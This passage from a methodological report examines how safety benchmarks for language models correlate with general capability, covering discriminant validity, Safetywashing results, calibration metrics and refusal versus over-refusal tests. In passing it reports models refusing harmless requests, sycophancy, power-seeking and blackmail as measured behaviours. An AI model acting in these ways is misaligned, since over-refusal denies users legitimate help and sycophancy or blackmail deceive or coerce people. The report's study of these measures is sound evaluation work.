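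Rönkkö and Cho classify the result by the upper limit of that interval, or by the size of the lower limit if the correlation is negative:

| Upper limit | Class | What they advise |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | No problem | Report no evidence of a problem, which isn't proof that there is none |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | Marginal | Discuss the possible cause; treating the traits as distinct is probably safe |
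| 0.9 to 1 | Moderate | Check earlier studies of the same traits or tests before interpreting the results |
| 1 or more | Severe | Rethink the definitions, the tests or both |

Using the upper limit puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the traits differ. The common alternative is to test whether the correlation differs from exactly 1, but with a large enough sample, even a correlation of 0.98 will pass that test.

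Rönkkö and Cho argue that simulations can't find an ideal cutoff and that researchers in a field have to agree on one. In the studies they reviewed, researchers almost always treated correlations above 0.9 as a problem and those below 0.8 as acceptable, but disagreed about those in between. One team accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct at a correlation of 0.83, while another criticised "grit" as redundant with conscientiousness at 0.84. AI researchers haven't agreed on a cutoff yet, and they might reasonably choose a stricter one than 0.8 if they want to catch safetywashing.

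The fit check in step 3 is important for alignment tests because some honesty questions also require reasoning. Rönkkö and Cho simulated this kind of overlap with a true correlation of 0.70. When one in three questions on one test also depended on the other trait, and the statistical model ignored this, the average estimate rose to 0.82. With two in three, it rose to 0.89. When the model included these dependencies, the average returned to about 0.70, although individual estimates varied more. So a developer who finds a correlation of 0.85 between honesty and reasoning should look for honesty questions that only a good reasoner could pass before concluding that the traits are the same.

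### High correlations between different things

Even a perfectly estimated correlation isn't enough to tell whether two traits are distinct. Rönkkö and Cho point out that biological sex and gender identity can correlate above 0.99 in a population, although one is bodily and the other psychological, and they have different causes and consequences. They also imagine a study of hair colour and gender that samples only blond men and dark-haired women. Researchers couldn't separate the two variables in that sample, though they are almost unrelated in the wider population.

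A sample of language models has the same flaw if its most capable models have also had the most honesty training. Better questions can't fix this, so the developer needs different models, such as large ones without honesty training and small ones with it.

Two measures of the same trait can also correlate weakly. Rönkkö and Cho's example is a pair of thermometers, one of which works only above freezing and the other only below. Each shows zero when the temperature is outside its range, so their readings correlate at only about 0.45 although both measure temperature. Two honesty tests could also correlate weakly if one applied so little pressure that most models never lied and the other so much that most always did. Plotting the scores would show them bunched at the top and bottom, which a correlation coefficient does not show.

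### Separating traits from formats

The cross-format estimate of 0.70 depends on the two formats having nothing in common. A more ambitious statistical model, which psychometricians call the correlated-trait–correlated-method model, estimates that too. It gives every trait and every format its own factor:

$$X_{ij} = \lambda_{ij} T_i + \gamma_{ij} M_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is the score for trait $i$ in format $j$, and $\lambda_{ij}$ and $\gamma_{ij}$ are its loadings on the trait and the format. The traits can correlate with each other, and so can the formats.

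With three traits and two formats, there are 16 unknowns: six trait loadings, six format loadings, three correlations between traits and one between formats. The six tests supply only 15 correlations, so many different answers can fit the data equally well. Two of the answers that reproduce every number in the invented matrix exactly are:

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trait's share of each score's variance | 0.49 | 0.32 |
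| Format's share | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Correlation between the formats | 0 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between honesty and reasoning | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Correlation between honesty and refusal | 0.20 | −0.21 |
| Correlation between refusal and reasoning | 0 | −0.52 |

A third format would raise the number of correlations to 36 and the number of unknowns to only 24. But the same trade-off remains if all the trait loadings are equal and all the format loadings are too. If they are nearly equal, many answers fit almost as well as the best one. The fitting software may then fail to converge, or may converge on an impossible result, such as a negative error variance. Marsh, Guo and colleagues, in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that this happens often, even with data simulated to match the statistical model.

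Analysts can get more stable results by simplifying the model, for instance by assuming that the formats are uncorrelated or by leaving out one format's factor. In the invented matrix, assuming uncorrelated formats gives exactly 0.70, but that result depends largely on the assumption. Marsh and colleagues note that experts don't agree on which version to use.

Their own solution is to fit an ordinary confirmatory factor analysis with one factor for every combination of trait and method, rather than try to split each score. Each factor is measured by several questions where possible. This produces a multitrait-multimethod matrix already corrected for random error. They then test Campbell and Fiske's original criteria on this matrix and attach a standard error to each comparison.

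They demonstrated this on 18,047 eighth-grade students in Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. The traits included self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject), aspirations and achievement. Five school subjects served as the methods. The same trait in two different subjects correlated at 0.43 on average. This was 0.28 higher than the average for different traits in different subjects, with a standard error of 0.003, so the data easily met the second criterion. The same-trait average was only 0.04 higher than the average for different traits in the same subject, so the data barely met the third criterion, although with so many students this difference was still clearly more than chance. For mathematics, there was no difference.

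In the alignment example, this approach would use six factors. Multiple-choice honesty would correlate at 0.80 with multiple-choice reasoning and at $0.49/0.74 = 0.66$ with free-text honesty, so honesty still fails the third criterion after correction. The approach keeps the effect of the format in the matrix, visible to the developer, and doesn't depend on a guess about how the formats are related, but it can't supply a single figure for the correlation between the traits.

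### How many models it takes

Marsh and colleagues recommend more than 200 subjects and at least three questions or other indicators per factor. Studies of language models usually have far fewer subjects. Contreras, for example, computed a multitrait-multimethod matrix from 25 models. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) assessed discriminant validity from 28 data points (seven models on four datasets each) and warns that these points aren't fully independent.

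A standard approximation shows how little a small sample can establish. Fisher's transformation turns a correlation $r$ into a quantity $z$ whose chance variation depends only on the number of models, $n$:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

To get a 95% interval, the analyst adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts back. The table shows these intervals for a correlation of 0.70 from error-free tests and for the cross-format estimate of 0.70, which is 0.34 divided by 0.49. The intervals in the last column are rough because they treat the 0.49 as known exactly and use only one of the two cross-format correlations.

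| Independent models | 0.70 from error-free tests | 0.70 after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 | −0.24 to 1.39 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 | 0.15 to 1.16 |
| 75 | 0.56 to 0.80 | 0.26 to 1.08 |
| 200 | 0.62 to 0.76 | 0.44 to 0.94 |

With 20 models and perfect tests, the data are compatible with both a modest relation and one that Rönkkö and Cho would call marginal. Bringing the upper limit of the interval below 0.8 would take about 75 models with perfect tests. By the same rough method, it would take about 1,200 with realistic tests, because dividing by 0.49 doubles both the estimate and the width of its interval. Making the tests more reliable and less dependent on format may therefore be easier than finding more models.

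Comparing two correlations is even harder. Honesty fails the third criterion because of the gap between 0.59 and 0.49, and it would take roughly 300 models for that gap to be statistically significant. With a few dozen models, a researcher could not tell whether the honesty test had passed or failed.

Two published correlations based on few models have wide intervals. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) compared its scores for eight models with their MMLU scores and found a rank correlation of 0.64, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.93. It drew no conclusion from this about the overall score. The agent-safety audit's correlation of −0.64 with seven models has an interval of about −0.94 to 0.22, which includes the near-zero correlation found with 18 models.

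### Models from the same family

All these calculations assume independent models, but many models are closely related. A developer may release one base model in several sizes, and others may train their own versions of it. Anthropologists call the general difficulty Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889. As *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) explains, societies that share a history aren't independent evidence about how two customs are connected.

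Suppose a study has 60 models in 12 families of five. If all the models were independent, a correlation of 0.70 would have an interval of 0.54 to 0.81. If the five members of each family were exact copies, the study would effectively have 12 models, and the interval would be 0.21 to 0.91. Real families fall between these extremes.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) measured how alike 17 models were when answering questions about images. Their patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them, and by one measure the 17 had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. That figure applies to votes on single questions, and the same questions tend to be hard for all models, so it isn't the right sample size for a correlation between two benchmarks. The resemblance also varies. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*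 (2026) reports correlations between a base model and its instruction-tuned version of 0.65 for Llama 3 8B, 0.53 for Mistral 7B and 0.44 for Gemma 7B. Models with a shared base were more alike on average, but some were no more alike than unrelated models.

The simplest solution is to keep one model per family, which discards most of the data. Resampling whole families, a form of what statisticians call the cluster bootstrap, keeps all of it:

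1. Sort the models into families.
2. Draw as many families as there are in the study, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Include every model of a family each time it is drawn.
3. Recalculate everything from this new sample, including the reliabilities and the corrected correlation.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

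If one family produces most of the correlation, the interval will be wide because the results depend heavily on how often that family is drawn. Recalculating the reliabilities each time also includes the uncertainty that the usual interval leaves out. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), resampling whole groups of related conversations made the intervals about 1.5 times as wide as treating each conversation as independent. That study also resampled the conversations within each group. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes this two-stage version as more conservative than resampling groups alone.

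The developer also has to decide how to group models into families. Grouping by base model is natural for capabilities. For honesty or refusal, the training done after the base model may matter more, as the title of the conversation study suggests, so grouping by company could be better. Running the analysis both ways would show whether the choice affects the result.

Resampling needs a reasonable number of families. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) used 10,000 resamples for its 16 families of datasets, but described the method as unreliable for its six families of algorithms, so it left out one of those at a time instead. This can reveal that a result depends on a single family, but it doesn't give a confidence interval. A developer whose models come from only five or six companies can likewise leave out one company at a time, and should treat any interval from such a sample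 as too narrow.

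## Correlating safety benchmarks with a general capability score

A full multitrait-multimethod matrix requires tests that mostly don't exist yet. Researchers can run a simpler check on existing benchmarks. They combine each model's exam results into a general capability score, then see whether a safety benchmark ranks the models in the same order. *Safetywashing*, by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and others at the Center for AI Safety and several universities, started this line of work in 2024. The check compares a safety benchmark with only one rival trait, capability, and doesn't test whether two safety benchmarks agree. It is still useful because capability is the main rival explanation for a good honesty score.

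### From twelve exams to one number

The team analysed 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. All had downloadable weights, and they ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters. The procedure has five steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. The team used twelve, including MMLU, school mathematics problems and tests of common sense.
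2. Standardise each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that every exam counts on the same scale.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the set of weights (with squares that add up to 1) that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible.
4. Use each model's weighted total as its general capability score.
5. Orient each safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model, and compute the rank correlation between it and the capability score. This is the benchmark's capability correlation.

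In symbols, if $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s standardised score on exam $j$ and $w_j$ is the exam's weight, the capability score is:

$$g_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

The general capability score gives more weight to capability benchmarks whose results rise and fall with the others. Among the chat models, scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Each score is meaningful only relative to those of the other models in the table.

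The first component captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' exam scores and 78.3% in the base models'. That sounds like evidence for a single underlying ability, but it mostly restates how strongly the exams correlate. If $b$ standardised exams all correlate with each other at $r$, the first component's share is:

$$\frac{1 + (b-1)r}{b}$$

The chat models' scores on the twelve exams had an average correlation of 0.675. With these values, the formula gives a share of 0.70, almost exactly what the team found. This match doesn't establish whether the component is a real trait.

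The capability score follows scale very closely. The team estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. Among the base models, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.965 with the capability score.

### Which benchmarks track capability

These are some of the capability correlations:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models |
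|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, used in research on supervising very capable models | +0.89 | +0.91 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | +0.82 | +0.70 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 | +0.70 |
| MT-Bench | Conversations graded by a model judge | +0.79 | +0.64 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Questions about social groups that the passage answers | +0.77 | +0.84 |
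| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models' replies | +0.62 | – |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Questions about social groups that the passage leaves open | −0.37 | +0.31 |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −0.43 | −0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.66 |
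| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks | −0.89 | −0.91 |

*Safetywashing* compares these numbers with the average correlation of 0.675 between two capability exams and the correlation of 0.815 between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. It classes correlations below 0.40 as low. By these standards, around half of the safety benchmarks it examines correlate highly with capability.

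Their own results include a closer comparison, because each of the twelve exams also correlates with the capability score. For chat models, these correlations average 0.83 and range from 0.62 for a set of competition mathematics problems to 0.90 for medical questions. MMLU's correlation is 0.83, almost the same as those of ETHICS (0.82) and TruthfulQA (0.81). The exams' correlations are slightly inflated because the exams are part of the score. So someone who knew only how these models ranked on each test would have little reason to call ETHICS a safety benchmark and MMLU a capability benchmark.

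The 0.40 cutoff is much less precise than it looks. By the approximation from the previous section, a correlation of 0.40 across 26 models has a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.68, while the interval for ETHICS is about 0.64 to 0.92. Even these intervals are too narrow, because eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen1.5. The study's results therefore separate ETHICS from the jailbreak tests, but they don't show which side of the cutoff nearby benchmarks fall on.

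The team treated negative correlations as low, which makes sense for their purpose, since a developer can't pass off a bigger model as a safer one if bigger models score worse. But a strongly negative correlation still means that the benchmark and the exams carry much of the same information. WMDP is a multiple-choice knowledge test with its accuracy reversed, so its correlation of −0.89 means that dangerous knowledge rises with general knowledge. Training that simply damaged a model would improve its WMDP score. The sycophancy result is harder to interpret, because more capable models may be more inclined to please, or they may just be better at working out what the user wants to hear.

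A rank correlation also doesn't show how much a score changes. MACHIAVELLI scores barely differed between the models, so the correlation of −0.50 is based on the order of very similar scores. A developer can use a benchmark for safetywashing only if extra capability raises its score noticeably.

ETHICS asks models to recognise moral considerations, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test record what models do. The team suggested that tests of moral knowledge may track capability more closely than tests of behaviour, but warned against relying on that distinction without measuring. Their results on adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands inputs designed to make it fail) support the warning:

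- ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, has a capability correlation of 0.82.
- AdvGLUE, which adds typos and misleading rewordings to ordinary language tests, has a correlation of 0.66. The same tests without those changes have a correlation of 0.62, so the attacks did nothing to separate robustness from capability.
- Three jailbreak tests have correlations between −0.28 and −0.43.

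Image classifiers show the same split. Accuracy on naturally confusing photographs correlated at 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to small, deliberately computed pixel changes correlated at −0.42. Both are kinds of robustness, and before seeing these correlations, one could argue that either is distinct from capability.

A benchmark's correlation with capability also depends on how the benchmark combines its parts. When chat models answered TruthfulQA's questions in free text, the truthfulness of their answers had a correlation of only 0.33 with capability, but "I have no comment" counts as truthful. The correlation rose to 0.73 when the score also required answers to be informative. The five parts of ETHICS have correlations from 0.39 to 0.75, all lower than the 0.82 for the whole benchmark. This would be expected if the parts share mostly capability, because combining them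 averages out what is particular to each.

The correlations also depend on the kind of model tested. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks correlated with capability at −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models, and the correlation for BBQ's ambiguous questions changed sign. Base models have had no refusal training, so whether a jailbreak works on them probably depends largely on whether they can write the harmful text. Chat models have had different amounts and kinds of refusal training, which weakens the link between jailbreak resistance and capability.

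### Why two measures of calibration disagree

Calibration shows how the choice of formula can turn a measure of disposition into a measure of competence. The *Safetywashing* team compared two standard formulas. Suppose a model answers a question with confidence $c$, and let $A$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the two:

$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\left[(c - A)^2\right]$$

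The root-mean-square calibration error first groups answers by confidence. If $\pi_c$ is the share of answers given with confidence $c$ that are right, it equals:

$$\text{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(c - \pi_c)^2\right]}$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the calibration error, so both are reversed here to make higher mean better. Across chat models, the Brier score had a rank correlation of 0.955 with accuracy on MMLU, while the calibration error had one of 0.201. For image classifiers, the correlations were 0.985 and 0.152.

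The algebra explains the difference. Among answers given with confidence $c$, a share $\pi_c$ are right and contribute $(1-c)^2$ each, and the rest are wrong and contribute $c^2$ each. The average is:

$$\pi_c(1-c)^2 + (1-\pi_c)c^2 = c^2 - 2c\pi_c + \pi_c = (c-\pi_c)^2 + \pi_c(1-\pi_c)$$

Averaging over all levels of confidence gives:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(c-\pi_c)^2\right]}_{\text{RMSCE}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\pi_c(1-\pi_c)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

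The first term is the calibration error squared. The second, called refinement, doesn't depend on whether the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. It is 0.25 if half the answers at each level of confidence are right, and shrinks to 0 as that share approaches 100%. A more accurate model therefore tends to get a better Brier score even if it is no better calibrated.

Here are two invented models, the first of them before and after an adjustment to its stated confidence:

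| | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error squared | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Model A, adjusted | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The adjustment changes only model A's stated confidence, so refinement stays the same and the whole improvement from 0.28 to 0.24 comes from calibration. But model B still has a much better Brier score than the adjusted model A, even though model A is now perfectly calibrated and model B is overconfident. The Brier score is therefore sound for comparing calibration techniques on one model but misleading for comparing calibration between models. So a measure's high correlation with capability doesn't rule out using it to test one training method.

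The team's own Brier scores averaged the squared gap over all the answer options rather than only the chosen one. With four options, refinement in that version also falls, from about 0.19 for a model that can only guess to 0 for one that is always right.

Another of the team's results fits this explanation. They rescaled each model's confidence to reduce its calibration error, which should leave the Brier score consisting almost entirely of refinement. On MMLU, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy rose to 0.999, while the calibration error's fell to −0.08. Calibration error can correlate more strongly with accuracy, however. Without rescaling, the correlation was 0.39 on medical questions and 0.48 on questions about everyday physical tasks.

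The team doubts that researchers would keep to a rule allowing measures like the Brier score only within a single model, because they have ignored similar rules before. For example, BBQ's creators present its disambiguated questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, not as a test of bias, but Google DeepMind reported results on the disambiguated questions as a safety metric for its Gemma models. The team therefore prefers measures that exclude competence by design, such as the calibration error.

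### Subtracting capability from a correlation

Most benchmarks don't split so neatly by algebra. The usual alternative is the partial correlation that Wang and colleagues used in their audit, which estimates how strongly two scores would correlate among models of equal capability. If scores 1 and 2 correlate at $r_{12}$, and their correlations with capability are $r_{1g}$ and $r_{2g}$, the formula is:

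$$r_{12\cdot g} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1g}r_{2g}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1g}^2)(1-r_{2g}^2)}}$$

Suppose two honesty tests correlate at 0.60 with each other and at 0.70 each with the capability score. If they had nothing but capability in common, they would correlate at $0.70 \times 0.70 = 0.49$. The formula subtracts that and divides by the share of variance that capability doesn't explain:

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} = \frac{0.11}{0.51} = 0.22$$

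Most of the apparent agreement between the honesty tests is gone. With 26 models, the 95% interval for the remaining correlation of 0.22 would run from about −0.20 to 0.56, so the true correlation could be zero.

The calculation assumes that the capability score measures capability perfectly. If its reliability is only 0.8, each honesty test's correlation with true capability is $0.70/\sqrt{0.8} = 0.78$. Capability then accounts for a correlation of 0.61 between the tests, slightly more than the 0.60 observed, and the partial correlation becomes −0.03. Controlling for an imperfect capability score therefore removes too little of capability's effect, and what remains looks like honesty.

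Skills that the exams don't cover cause the same problem, and collecting better measures of them can be difficult. Wang and colleagues piloted a benchmark of tool use but found that it rewarded strict adherence to tool-calling syntax. They also warn that error in the capability measure can weaken an adjusted correlation when the two scores relate to capability in opposite directions. For example, if two scores are uncorrelated, but one correlates with true capability at 0.5 and the other at −0.5, their partial correlation should be 0.33. A capability measure with a reliability of 0.8 gives 0.25 instead.

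The opposite mistake is to remove too much. More capable models may really be more honest, for instance because they better understand the consequences of a lie. Suppose that both tests measure only honesty, apart from random error, and that honesty correlates with capability at 0.90. If each test has a reliability of 0.60, the tests will correlate at 0.60 with each other and at 0.70 with capability, as before. Adjusting for capability still cuts the correlation between the tests from 0.60 to 0.22, even though all of it came from honesty.

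The same three correlations could therefore come from a pair of contaminated tests or a pair of good ones, and no adjustment based on those correlations can show which. Holding knowledge fixed for each question, as MASK does, provides evidence that is not available from the correlations.

### Release dates

Safety benchmark scores may also correlate with capability because newer models tend to be more capable and have usually had more safety training. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. Suppose a safety benchmark correlates at 0.75 with release date, only because developers get better at safety training every year. It will then correlate with capability at about $0.88 \times 0.75 = 0.66$, even if capability has no effect on safety.

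Release date seems to account for only part of the general score. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that release date explained about half of the variation in the main capability factor across its models. Adjusting every benchmark for date reduced that factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. The reduction was larger, 24.1 percentage points, in an analysis based on separate base models. The factor was still the largest after the main adjustment, so models of the same age also differ in general capability.

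There are two good replies to the objection about dates for the strongest results in *Safetywashing*. The base models hadn't been through the safety training that chat models receive, yet ETHICS and TruthfulQA still correlated with capability at 0.70. And much of the range in capability comes from models of different sizes within one generation, such as the eight Qwen1.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters. Neither reply helps much with jailbreaks and sycophancy, where a developer's training choices probably matter more. Those benchmarks' correlations could change whenever developers change their methods, and *Safetywashing* recommends recalculating them as new training techniques come into use.

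Researchers can also calculate the correlation within each developer's models, which removes some of the differences in training. Wang and colleagues did this for the six developers with at least four models each. Capability's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks averaged −0.14, and its correlation with resisting jailbreaks averaged +0.26. Both correlations were positive for some developers and negative for others. With so few models per developer, these averages are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that more capable models are reliably safer in either way.

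### What a high or low correlation implies

*Safetywashing* argues that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and its scores correlate highly with capability, future models will probably have more of that property anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve. When a safety score mostly measures capability, the paper cites its separate name as an example of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names.

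This is reasonable advice about where to spend research effort, but a property that improves with scale can still matter. People use today's models, including small ones. Even the most capable model may rank first on a benchmark but fail too often to be safe, and improvement with scale may stop before it reaches an acceptable level.

The team also concluded that efforts to align models with human preferences are largely efforts to make them more capable. The evidence is strong for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, where a more knowledgeable or better-written answer naturally wins votes. It is weaker for alignment in general, because different tests of the same goal can give different results. TruthfulQA scores correlate strongly with capability, but honesty scores on MASK, which separates lying from ignorance, fell as training compute rose.

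The team acknowledges that a low correlation with general capability doesn't make a benchmark good. The benchmark also has to agree with other tests of the same trait. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the team's data to correlate nine "safetywashing-proof" benchmarks with each other. Many of the correlations were very low, except among the three jailbreak tests. The benchmarks cover different behaviours, so they needn't agree, but the low correlations leave most of them without convergent support. The agreement among the jailbreak tests is also weaker evidence than it appears, because all three apply their attacks to the same set of harmful requests.

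### Newer models

Later work has confirmed the general finding on newer models, though the effect is small. Desai and colleagues looked at benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour across 53 models. On average, the absolute correlations of these benchmarks with capability benchmarks were only 0.04 higher than with benchmarks of other safety concepts. The difference was 0.04 among models released before October 2024 and 0.06 among later ones. They also found that accuracy on BBQ was closer to reasoning than to bias. The study included several of the same tests as earlier work, such as ETHICS, WMDP and BBQ, so it is better evidence that the pattern holds for new models than for new tests.

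The relationship between capability and jailbreak resistance may have changed. In 2024, more capable chat models resisted jailbreaks slightly less well. Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.08) across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, but a positive one (+0.34, interval 0.03 to 0.60) after adding newer models for a total of 41. They used different attacks from the earlier study, and the change between their own two samples could be chance. Still, a shift in this direction would make sense if developers now put more effort into making their strongest models resist jailbreaks.

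Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.10 between LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) ratings and safety in agents under pressure to use a forbidden tool. Those ratings measure capability imperfectly, which would weaken the correlation. But *The Price of Intelligence* reports a correlation of 0.70 in absolute value between LMArena rankings and its own capability measure, so a rough correction only raises the 0.10 to 0.14.

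The developer appears to matter more for these behaviours. Wang and colleagues compared seven developers with at least three models each, after adjusting for capability. By their measure of effect size, differences between developers accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% in resisting jailbreaks. Part of this could be skill that their two exams missed, but differences in training could still explain much of it.

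## What 56 benchmarks show about concepts and test formats

Comparing a safety benchmark with a general capability score can reveal only whether the benchmark is measuring capability. A refusal test might instead measure caution, or a writing style that model judges score highly, and comparing it with exam scores would reveal neither. Desai and colleagues therefore compared 56 benchmarks with one another, using 53 models from 31 families. Seventeen of the benchmarks test capabilities and 39 test some aspect of safety.

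### Fitting the 1959 criteria to existing benchmarks

Developers built today's benchmarks one at a time, so they lack most of the combinations of trait and format that Campbell and Fiske's design needs. Few benchmarks, if any, have been properly validated, so when a new refusal test gives different results from an old one, the new one may be more accurate.

Desai and colleagues got round both problems by comparing groups of benchmarks. They read what each benchmark's paper claims to measure and gave benchmarks with similar aims the same label. The four capability labels are reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The seven safety labels are refusal, over-refusal, safety detection (spotting unsafe content), ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias. They then asked three questions:

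1. Do benchmarks with the same label rank models in a similar order, whatever their format?
2. Do they agree more with each other than with benchmarks that have other labels?
3. Do benchmarks with the same format or design agree more than their labels would predict?

They could ask the third question only about small groups of benchmarks in which the format or design varies.

Before the main analysis, the researchers dropped eight of the 56 benchmarks, leaving 48. On four of them, the best model barely beat the median one. On the other four, the ranking of three models disagreed with published results from HELM, a large evaluation project at Stanford. The answer format affected scores on one of these, bAbI. Its instructions asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north", and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

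### Which labels hold together

Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly ranked the models similarly, but safety benchmarks often didn't, and their average correlation within a label was 0.29 lower. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. The gap between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among models released since October 2024 (0.38) than among older ones (0.21), so weak older models don't explain the gap.

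Overall scores can hide a lot, so Desai and colleagues also analysed answers to single questions, on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, A and B, they fitted two statistical models from item response theory. The first gives each language model $m$ a single trait level for both benchmarks:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_m - b_i)$$

Here $b_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$. The second replaces $\theta_m$ with $\theta_m^A$ for questions from A and $\theta_m^B$ for questions from B. They hid 20% of the answers, fitted both versions to the rest, and measured how well each predicted the hidden answers, using the AUROC. The result is the improvement from using two traits:

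$$\Delta\text{AUC} = \text{AUC}_{\text{two traits}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{one trait}}$$

A value near zero means that one trait describes the pair about as well as two. The two-trait version doesn't win automatically, because extra flexibility is no help in predicting hidden answers unless the traits really differ. The average improvements were:

| Pairs of benchmarks | Improvement from two traits |
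|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| One ethics, one capability | 0.012 |
| One unsafe behaviour, one capability | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Two safety benchmarks with the same label therefore have less in common than two capability benchmarks that share one. The published intervals around these averages are narrow (0.0319 to 0.0326 for the safety pairs), but they come from resampling only the questions. A different set of models could change the averages by more than the width of these intervals.

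*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the refusal benchmark HarmBench, suggests why such tests disagree. HarmBench mixes direct harmful requests, harmful requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. In results from 81 models, three factors, one for each kind of request, predicted held-out answers better than any single factor. The direct and contextual factors correlated at 0.785, but the copyright factor correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Whether a model reproduces a protected text probably depends mostly on what it has memorised. Two refusal benchmarks with different mixtures of requests could therefore rank models differently even if both are well made. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise found that no single "safety ability" could summarise eight safety benchmarks.

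### Which labels can be told apart

Benchmarks with the same capability label correlated with one another, but leaving out summarization, those with different labels correlated just as strongly on average. In the table, two traits improve prediction no more for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test (0.011) than for two reasoning tests (0.016). Reasoning and knowledge may still be distinct, because larger models tend to be better at both, and a sample of released models therefore contains few that are good at one but not the other.

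Ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks also lean slightly towards capability in parts of the question-level analysis. The value for an ethics test paired with a capability test was 0.012, the same as for two capability tests.

On privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models tend to score as less safe, partly because of how the benchmarks are scored. WMDP, for example, reverses a knowledge score, so models that know more get lower safety scores. It also counts refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions, so its low knowledge score partly reflects its tendency to refuse.

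### Refusal against over-refusal

The clearest separation was between refusing harmful requests and avoiding over-refusal. With both scored so that higher is better, their average correlation was −0.42. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

A developer therefore can't use one score in place of the other, but both scores may still reflect a single disposition. For example, a general willingness to refuse would raise one score and lower the other. This would produce a large $\Delta$AUC because the one-trait version requires a higher trait level to help on both benchmarks. Desai and colleagues mention reversing scores to address this problem only for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so the 0.062 may largely reflect the scores moving in opposite directions.

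Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, offers a better way to split the scores. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, $F$ is the share of harmless ones it refuses, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Discriminability, $d'$, measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The criterion, $c$, measures its overall reluctance to refuse. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones has a $d'$ of 2.12 and a $c$ of −0.22. If training lowers $c$ by 0.5 and leaves $d'$ unchanged, the model will refuse 96% of harmful requests and 37% of harmless ones. Its score for refusing harmful requests goes up by six points, although it is no better at recognising harm.

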